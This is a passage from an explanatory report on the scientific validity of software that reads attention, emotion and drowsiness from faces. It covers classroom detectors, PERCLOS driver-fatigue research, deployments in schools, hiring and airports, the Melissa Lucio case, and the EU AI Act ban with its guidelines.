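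Students' average ratings correlated .60 with how hard they said they had thought, .62 with how absorbed they said they had been and .49 with their interest. These correlations are strong for this field, but they are for averages over 30 to 45 minutes, not for particular moments. The ratings correlated .30 with scores on a knowledge test after the session, so they accounted for about 9% of the variation in test scores. When the researchers controlled for background variables such as school grades, this link fell just short of statistical significance.

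The team then trained software to reproduce the ratings. The software could follow only 30 of the students, because laptops, bottles and other people hid the rest. Head pose and gaze together correlated .61 with the human ratings, and adding facial expressions did not improve that figure. The best version also used the behaviour of the student in the next seat, but its scores correlated only .08 with the knowledge test, so they barely predicted who had learned the material.

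Teachers in a lesson have more to do than trained raters watching a recording. *Analysis of Teachers’ Visual Behaviour in Classes* (2025), a review of eye-tracking research, found that teachers look more at pupils who speak or misbehave than at silent ones, and notice conspicuous behaviour more than quiet thinking.

Students also learn to look attentive. Fuller, Karunaratne and colleagues (2018), in *Development of a self-report instrument for measuring in-class student engagement*, concluded that pretending to engage is a significant and unrecognised problem. *Effects of context on the neural correlates of attention*, which recorded brain activity in a college class, makes the related point that years of schooling teach students to look at the teacher, so a teacher who relies on eye contact may misjudge who is engaged.

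Asking pupils whether they are paying attention is not a reliable test, because they may give the answer that makes them look good. In *Do Lessons in Nature Boost Subsequent Classroom Engagement?*, pupils consistently rated their own engagement so highly that the researchers dropped those ratings. The pupils' ratings of their classmates varied enough to be useful.

### Autistic people and people with ADHD

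Judging attention by where someone looks is less accurate for some people than for others. Clinicians treat unusual eye contact as one possible sign of autism, and the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, lists fidgeting and seeming not to listen among the signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A program that equates attention with a steady gaze and a still head is therefore likely to give people with these traits low attention scores even when they are paying attention.

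The webcam tracker Chiasm made larger errors after people had moved their heads, so a pupil who fidgets could have their gaze measured less accurately as well as interpreted less favourably.

There is little direct evidence about how well detectors work for neurodivergent learners, including autistic people and people with ADHD, partly because researchers have left them out. Bodonhelyi and colleagues excluded neurodivergent participants from two of their webcam datasets to keep the results comparable, so their scores for those datasets don't measure how well detectors work for this group. One of the datasets came from a 2025 study by Jaiyeola and colleagues, who included neurodivergent readers and found that models tailored to individuals were more accurate. A school would need examples from each student before it could use such a model.

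### Sleepy drivers

Detecting drowsiness is the most successful use of cameras to measure attention. The standard measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that a person's eyes are at least 80% closed. A driver whose lids are that low for 9 seconds in a minute has a PERCLOS of 15%. The measure is meant to capture slow drooping of the eyelids, so some versions leave out ordinary blinks. The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools has an exception for safety.

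In *Evaluation of techniques for ocular measurement as an index of fatigue* (1998), Dinges, Mallis and colleagues compared PERCLOS with several other measures. Fourteen men stayed awake for 42 hours. Every two hours they spent 20 minutes pressing a button whenever a light appeared, and the researchers counted a lapse if a man failed to respond within half a second. Scorers watched video of the men's faces and rated how far their eyes had closed.

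Glare spoiled the video of four men. For the other ten, the correlation between PERCLOS and the number of lapses across the 20 sessions ranged from .67 to .97 and averaged about .88, according to figures in the Federal Highway Administration's *PERCLOS*, a summary of the study. PERCLOS also matched lapses better than the men's own sleepiness ratings did.

*PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* (Abe, 2023) reports that PERCLOS rises when people miss sounds as well as lights, so it reflects a drowsy brain as well as closed eyes blocking the view. A better reason for caution is that lapses and drooping lids both increase over a sleepless night, which makes a high correlation over 42 hours easier to get than a correct warning about the next minute. The minute-to-minute correlations were consistently lower.

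PERCLOS has several known weaknesses:

- **Moderate tiredness.** In one driving simulator, people who had lost two to four hours of sleep showed no increase.
- **Age.** After 29 hours awake, older drivers on a closed track drifted in their lane more than usual, but their PERCLOS did not change. Younger drivers' PERCLOS rose.
- **Speed.** A microsleep lasts seconds, while PERCLOS needs about half a minute of data or more.
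- **Open eyes.** Some exhausted people fall asleep without closing their eyes, and a driver reading a text message is wide awake.
- **Equipment.** Glasses, reflections and head movements can hide the eyes, and devices that define closure differently give different values.

Trutschel, Sirois and colleagues, in *PERCLOS*, called the measure outdated. They recorded 16 young volunteers in a driving simulator overnight and trained programs to tell alert periods from fatigued ones. Programs using PERCLOS were wrong 26% to 35% of the time, compared with 10% to 13% for programs using electrical signals from the brain and eyes. The recordings were split at random into training and test data, so the same drivers were probably in both, which may have favored the programs using brain signals. Those signals also require electrodes, which few drivers would wear day to day.

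### Why drowsiness is easier to validate than boredom

Researchers can find out when PERCLOS is wrong without asking anyone to interpret a face, an advantage it has over every boredom or engagement detector.

| | Drowsiness | Boredom |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers produce it | Keep people awake | Give them a dull task, which may not bore everyone |
| What the camera looks for | Lowered eyelids | No established sign, and bored faces often look neutral |
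| What they check it against | Missed signals, drifting out of lane | The person's own report, or an observer's opinion |

*Drowsiness Metrics and Thresholds* judged a range of drowsiness measures against drivers' own ratings of their sleepiness. The measures caught only 64% to 74% of drowsy periods and raised false alarms in 22% to 32% of the others. If self-reports were the only check available, drowsiness detectors would look considerably worse, and developers could not tell whether the detector or the reports were at fault. Developers of boredom detectors have this problem now because they have only self-reports to check against.

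PERCLOS also lets a company make a narrower claim, that a driver with drooping eyelids is more likely to miss something on the road, without saying anything about how the driver feels. Schools could ask for the same kind of evidence, such as whether a sign on pupils' faces predicts which parts of a lesson they forget. A good result would show that the sign was useful for deciding what to teach again, which has not yet been shown for boredom scores. It would not show that the pupils had been bored, because pupils forget things for many reasons.

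## Face-reading in schools, hiring and courts, and the rules on it

Schools, employers and security agencies began reading faces and behaviour without good evidence that it worked for their purposes. Some of these programmes have ended, and since February 2025 EU law has banned using software to infer emotions at work and in education. Shops, advertisers and police forces in the EU may still use it.

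### Classroom cameras

In 2018 Hangzhou No. 11 High School in eastern China installed cameras that scanned a class every 30 seconds. The software recorded what pupils were doing, such as reading, writing or leaning on the desk, and gave each face a label such as happy, angry or neutral. It alerted the teacher when a pupil seemed too inattentive. Anyone in the room could see whether a pupil was leaning on a desk, but checking a label such as "angry" required asking the pupil. News reports did not describe any test of the labels against what pupils felt or learned. In September 2019, after complaints about cameras at a university in Nanjing, China's education ministry said it would restrict facial recognition in schools.

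In Hong Kong, Find Solution AI sold a program called 4 Little Trees, which watched pupils through their own cameras as they did exercises at home and reported their emotions to the teacher. CNN reported in 2021 that 83 schools were using it. The company said pupils who learned with the program did 10% better in exams. Even if that is right, the exercises themselves could have produced the gain, and better marks would not show that the program identified emotions correctly.

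In 2022 the chipmaker Intel and Classroom Technologies, which sells teaching software built on Zoom, were developing a tool to alert teachers when a student was bored, distracted or confused. It combined facial expressions with what the student was doing on the computer. Psychologists had labelled the videos of students used to train it, so, like most of the classroom detectors described earlier, it was learning to match observers' judgements.

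Intel's researchers had tried a related system for a semester with one teacher in two classrooms. They reported that the teacher gave students more help and that the students were less bored. These results are more useful than an accuracy score because they measure whether lessons improved. But a teacher who knows that researchers are studying how much help students get may give more of it even without the system. A fair comparison would give some teachers alerts about randomly chosen students instead.

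### Video interviews

HireVue, an American company, sells software for recorded job interviews. Its programs once scored candidates on their facial movements, words and voice, and employers used the scores to decide whom to consider further. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces in new assessments. It said its own research had found that facial data was much less closely related to job performance than the other things it measured.

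HireVue could find this out because its programs predicted something that employers record. A developer who claims to detect enthusiasm has no such record to check against. Checking predictions of job performance is still imperfect, because the record often consists of managers' ratings, and a manager may prefer the same lively faces that the program scores highly.

Automated interviews can still cause problems when they don't analyze faces. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint in Colorado for a deaf Indigenous woman who was denied a promotion at the software company Intuit after a HireVue interview. The group alleged that automated speech recognition works worse for deaf speakers. HireVue denied the claims and said that Intuit had not used an AI assessment.

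### Airport screening

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) trained officers to look for passengers who showed signs of stress, fear or deception. The programme, called SPOT, drew partly on Ekman's work. Officers gave passengers points for particular behaviours, sent those with enough points to extra screening and called the police about some of them.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, reported that officers picked out about 152,000 people in this way between May 2004 and August 2008. This led to about 1,100 arrests, fewer than one for every 100 people. Many of the arrests were over immigration status, outstanding warrants or false documents, so they are weak evidence that the officers could spot someone planning an attack.

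A government validation study published in 2011 found that officers identified offenders more often than random selection did. The GAO criticised its design, partly because the officers knew which passengers they had selected at random and may have searched them less carefully. By 2013 the TSA had spent about $900 million on the programme. That year the GAO cited reviews of more than 400 studies, in which people detected deception from behaviour at about the rate of chance or slightly better, and recommended limiting the programme's funding. In 2017 it found that the TSA had no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 behaviours on a revised list.

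Defenders of behaviour detection reply that most of those studies involved trivial lies, and that someone smuggling a bomb has far more to hide. High stakes may make people behave differently, but innocent passengers can also be frightened, of flying or of the officers. The TSA needed to show that its officers could tell these passengers from smugglers.

### The Melissa Lucio case

In the case of Melissa Lucio, a woman on death row in Texas, a police officer claimed to read guilt from her gaze and posture, without using software. In July 2008 a jury convicted her of murdering her two-year-old daughter, Mariah. Lucio said that Mariah had fallen down some stairs two days before she died.

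Police questioned Lucio for about five hours on the night Mariah died. She asserted her innocence 86 times in words and 35 times in other ways before she made the statements that prosecutors treated as a confession, according to a Death Penalty Information Center count cited in *Melissa Lucio stays on Texas death row* (Brown, 2026). She eventually said she had slapped, pinched and bitten Mariah and agreed that she was responsible, but she never said she had caused the death.

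Victor Escalon, a Texas Ranger who took part in the questioning, told the jury that Lucio was not making eye contact and had her head down, and "right there and then, I knew she did something". He called the difference between suspects "black and white", saying that people who are hiding the truth slouch and look away, while an honest suspect gets upset and asks for a lawyer. The 138th Judicial District Court of Cameron County's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* quote his testimony.

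Escalon inferred shame from Lucio's posture, and guilt from the shame. Some psychologists would partly accept the first inference, since Keltner's group links a lowered head and averted eyes with embarrassment. The second does not follow, because Lucio had admitted not taking her daughter to a doctor after the fall. She could have been ashamed of that whether or not she had hit the girl. She may also have been exhausted, or grieving for the child, who had just died.

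As with scowls and anger, her posture is evidence of guilt only if guilty suspects slouch more often than innocent ones. To learn how often innocent suspects slouch, an officer would need recordings of suspects whom later evidence cleared. In *False Confessions*, an article about the case, the psychologist Saul Kassin writes that research has consistently found that such cues do not help distinguish truth from lies.

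Lucio had a documented history of abuse, and her lawyers wanted an expert to tell the jury that her demeanour and statements came from a habit of giving in to aggressive men. The trial judge, Arturo Nelson, refused to allow this, so the jury heard the Ranger's explanation of her posture and no expert offered a different one. In 2019 three federal appeals judges ruled in her favour over this refusal, but the full court reversed their decision in 2021.

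### The scientists' submission and the 2026 ruling

In 2022, before Lucio's scheduled execution on 27 April, her lawyers submitted a sworn statement by Barrett. Barrett wrote that Escalon's claim to have read Lucio's thoughts and emotions was "scientifically baseless and false". She explained that no single pattern of physical signals expresses guilt or innocence in everyone and in every situation. The psychiatrist Judith Edersheim worked on the submissions with Barrett and the Innocence Project, a group that helps wrongly convicted prisoners.

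Edersheim later described the case in a lecture, summarised in Vanderbilt Law School's *Defeating Brain Myths in the Courtroom*, and said that no psychologist had believed in universal expressions of emotion for at least 30 years. This is untrue, because Keltner and others still defend a version of the idea. The objection to Escalon's testimony did not depend on this claim, because even Ekman never proposed that slouching shows that someone has committed a crime.

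On 25 April 2022, two days before Lucio was due to be executed, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals halted the execution. It told the trial court to examine her claims that the jury had heard false testimony, that new scientific evidence undermined the conviction, that she was innocent and that the state had withheld evidence. The case went back to Nelson, who in October 2024 found that Escalon's testimony was false and had probably influenced the jury. He also found that prosecutors had withheld statements by Lucio's children that supported her account of the fall, and that a medical examiner had wrongly ruled out an accident. He recommended overturning the conviction.

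Nelson had no power to vacate the conviction, although Vanderbilt Law School's account says that he "vacated" it. Under Texas law his findings were recommendations to the Court of Criminal Appeals, which rejected all of them by five votes to four on 24 September 2026. The majority's reason was that the findings "exclusively reflect Applicant's interpretation of the evidence", as quoted in Runnels's *Lower court's findings on Melissa Lucio's innocence struck down* (2026). The majority also noted that Nelson had held no hearing to take evidence after the case returned to him a second time. Lucio remains on death row, and her lawyers told the Associated Press that they would go to the federal courts, according to ABC News' *Texas appeals court rejects ruling of innocence for woman on death row* (2026).

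The court's decision leaves Nelson's finding about Escalon without legal force, but it does not establish that posture reveals guilt. To win her false-testimony claim, Lucio had to show both that the testimony was false and that it mattered to the verdict, so a court can reject such a claim without accepting the science behind the testimony.

The case shows that a jury can hear an untested reading of someone's body from a witness who presents it as expertise. It is not evidence of how often software makes mistakes. Software is easier to challenge in one respect, because a defence lawyer could ask for its results on people whose guilt or innocence is known, but this helps only if the developer has run such a test. A program trained on officers' judgements would also learn to repeat them.

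### Microsoft's withdrawal, and who still sells

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its Azure Face service would stop inferring emotions. The company closed the feature to new customers at once and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. Microsoft's reasons were that experts did not agree on what "emotions" are, that the inferences might not hold across uses, regions and groups of people, and that the feature raised privacy concerns. It also stopped offering estimates of age, gender, hair and smiles to customers in general, because they could lead to stereotyping or unfair denial of services.

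Better training data might have reduced the racial differences that Lauren Rhue found in Microsoft's program in 2018, but it could not have resolved the company's first objection, that experts do not agree on what such a program should detect. Without that agreement, a company cannot say what a correct answer would be.

Microsoft said it would still use such features where they help disabled people, for example in Seeing AI, its app that blind people can choose to use for descriptions of their surroundings.

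Other companies still offer face-reading software. Noldus documents FaceReader, Amazon documents Rekognition's emotion labels, and iMotions promotes Affectiva's software for research. Companies can still legally sell such products in the EU, but not for inferring the emotions of staff or students.

### What the EU bans

The EU's AI Act bans selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, this and the Act's other original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

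The Act's preamble cites the "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" of emotion recognition as scientific reasons for concern. Reliability, specificity and generalisability are three of Barrett and colleagues' four tests. The preamble adds that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person's expressions vary over time. It also says that such systems can discriminate and intrude on privacy, and that workers and students are in a weak position to object.

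The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain how it interprets the ban. The Commission published them in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). They are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the ban means. The table gives some of their examples.

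| Situation | Position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| A school uses software to infer students' interest and attention | Banned |
| A school tracks where students look during an online exam | Allowed, unless the software also infers feelings such as anxiety |
| Someone learns a language at home with an app that reads emotions | Allowed, but banned if a school requires students to use it |
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger | Banned |
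| A call centre tracks its customers' anger | Allowed |
| An employer looks for emotions in job applicants | Banned |
| An employer measures boredom among staff | Banned, unless a lapse would be dangerous, for example near dangerous machines |
| A broadcaster counts how often its newsreaders smile | Allowed, because it infers no emotion |
| A transport company detects tired drivers | Allowed, because the Act counts fatigue as a physical state |

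The guidelines mainly distinguish between movements and feelings, so software may report that an employee is smiling but not that the employee is happy. Because the ban is on inference by AI, employers may still collect smile counts and draw their own conclusions from them.

Attention is a harder case because many people would not call it an emotion. The guidelines still ban systems that infer students' attention, and *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists monitoring the attention of students or teachers as an example. However, a school may track where students look during an exam. A program that reported "looked away from the screen for 40% of the lesson" would be a borderline case, since it records gaze but a teacher would read it as a measure of attention.

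The distinction between boredom and fatigue also depends on what a company says its software detects. A bored employee and a tired one may have the same drooping eyelids on camera. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that pain and fatigue can produce expressions that look like emotions. It also finds it unclear whether the ban covers moods, or software that detects emotions only as a side function, such as a meeting transcription program.

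The forum argues that the ban seems to leave out software that infers intentions, such as whether an employee plans to resign. The ban mentions only emotions, although the Act's definition of emotion recognition also includes intentions. The Commission's guidelines and the Dutch data protection authority interpret the ban as covering both. Courts may have to settle the question.

### The exceptions

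Under the guidelines, the medical and safety exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers treatment with devices that have been through the EU's approval process, not general monitoring of stress. Software to detect burnout or depression among staff remains banned. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, so an employer cannot rely on it for theft prevention.

Even a permitted system must be strictly necessary, and the employer must consider whether a less intrusive method would work. An employer who monitors workers' concentration around dangerous chemicals may not use the data to assess their performance. Drowsiness monitoring for drivers does not need the safety exception.

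The guidelines allow tools that help autistic students and employees, or that make work and study easier for blind and deaf people. These count as medical uses.

### Other uses in the EU

The ban covers only work and education. A shop may use emotion recognition on customers, and an advertiser may use it to choose what a billboard shows, unless the system breaks other rules, such as the Act's ban on harmful manipulation. The guidelines allow a supermarket to use cameras to detect someone about to commit a robbery, as long as it does not track employees and has safeguards. This is similar to what the TSA tried to do, and an error can lead to a more serious accusation than one in a classroom.

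The AI Act classes these other uses as high-risk, so companies must meet requirements for risk management, documentation, accuracy and human oversight, among others. In 2026 the EU postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the list of uses that includes emotion recognition (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). A separate duty to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition has applied since 2 August 2026.

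The accuracy requirement could achieve little if developers can meet it by matching annotators' labels.

EU data protection law also applies. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, the Hungarian regulator ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls with customers. It also said the bank had to consider how little power its employees had to object to voice analysis.

### Rules elsewhere

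American states have addressed face-reading mostly through discrimination and privacy law. Since 1 October 2025, California's employment regulations have stated that software analysing an applicant's facial expressions or tone of voice may discriminate, for instance by race or disability. The state's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, require many businesses to assess the risks before they use personal data to train emotion-recognition software. An Illinois law, also in force since January 2026, requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and forbids uses with a discriminatory effect.

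These laws don't require evidence that the software detects what its maker claims. Software that is equally inaccurate for everyone could comply with a rule against discrimination.

### Arguments for permitted uses

Developers argue that software can help where people already struggle to read faces. A teacher on a video call with 30 students cannot watch them all, and Classroom Technologies presented its work with Intel as a way to give these teachers information they lack. The aim is reasonable, but a teacher could pursue it without software that names feelings from faces, for example by setting a short question halfway through the lesson and seeing who gets it wrong.

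The case for such tools is stronger for disabled people. In 2019 researchers at Stanford University reported a randomised trial with 71 autistic children, some of whom used smart glasses that identified family members' facial expressions for them. Those children improved more than the others on a parent-rated measure of social skills, but the differences on the other main measures were not significant. The parents knew whether their child had the glasses, which may have affected their ratings.

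An assistive tool can make the same mistakes as any other. If an autistic employee's glasses label a colleague "angry" when the colleague is only reading small print, the employee may avoid them. A tool that reported "brows lowered" and listed several possible reasons would be harder to use quickly but would mislead less. The colleague may also not have agreed to have their face read.

### Why an accurate system could also harm

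Some critics would object even if the software worked perfectly. In a 2021 report on emotion recognition in China, the human rights group ARTICLE 19 called for a ban, arguing that the technology threatens privacy and free expression as well as lacking a sound scientific basis. The EU's data protection bodies said that using AI to infer emotions is "highly undesirable" and should generally be banned, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research.

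At present, an employee who resents a new manager can behave politely and keep the job. If the employer had a program that identified resentful staff without error, the employee would have to stop feeling resentful, or at least learn to hide any sign a camera could detect. Better accuracy makes this worse, because the employee can no longer say that the program was wrong.

Managers already read faces, and nobody proposes to ban that, but a manager watches a few people some of the time and forgets most of what they see, while a program can watch everybody all day and keep the results. People also know roughly what a colleague can notice and can adjust to it. One argument for monitoring is that, if accurate, it could find employees close to burnout and get them help. Some employees would want that, and they could choose a tool that shows the results only to them. The guidelines allow something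 similar for training, where a call-centre worker may use emotion recognition if the results do not reach the personnel department or affect the job.

The EU's ban partly adopts the critics' position. It makes no exception for software that passes scientific tests, so a program that detected boredom perfectly would still be illegal in an ordinary classroom. The preamble's scientific objections could weaken as the technology improves, but its concern about unequal power in schools and workplaces would remain.
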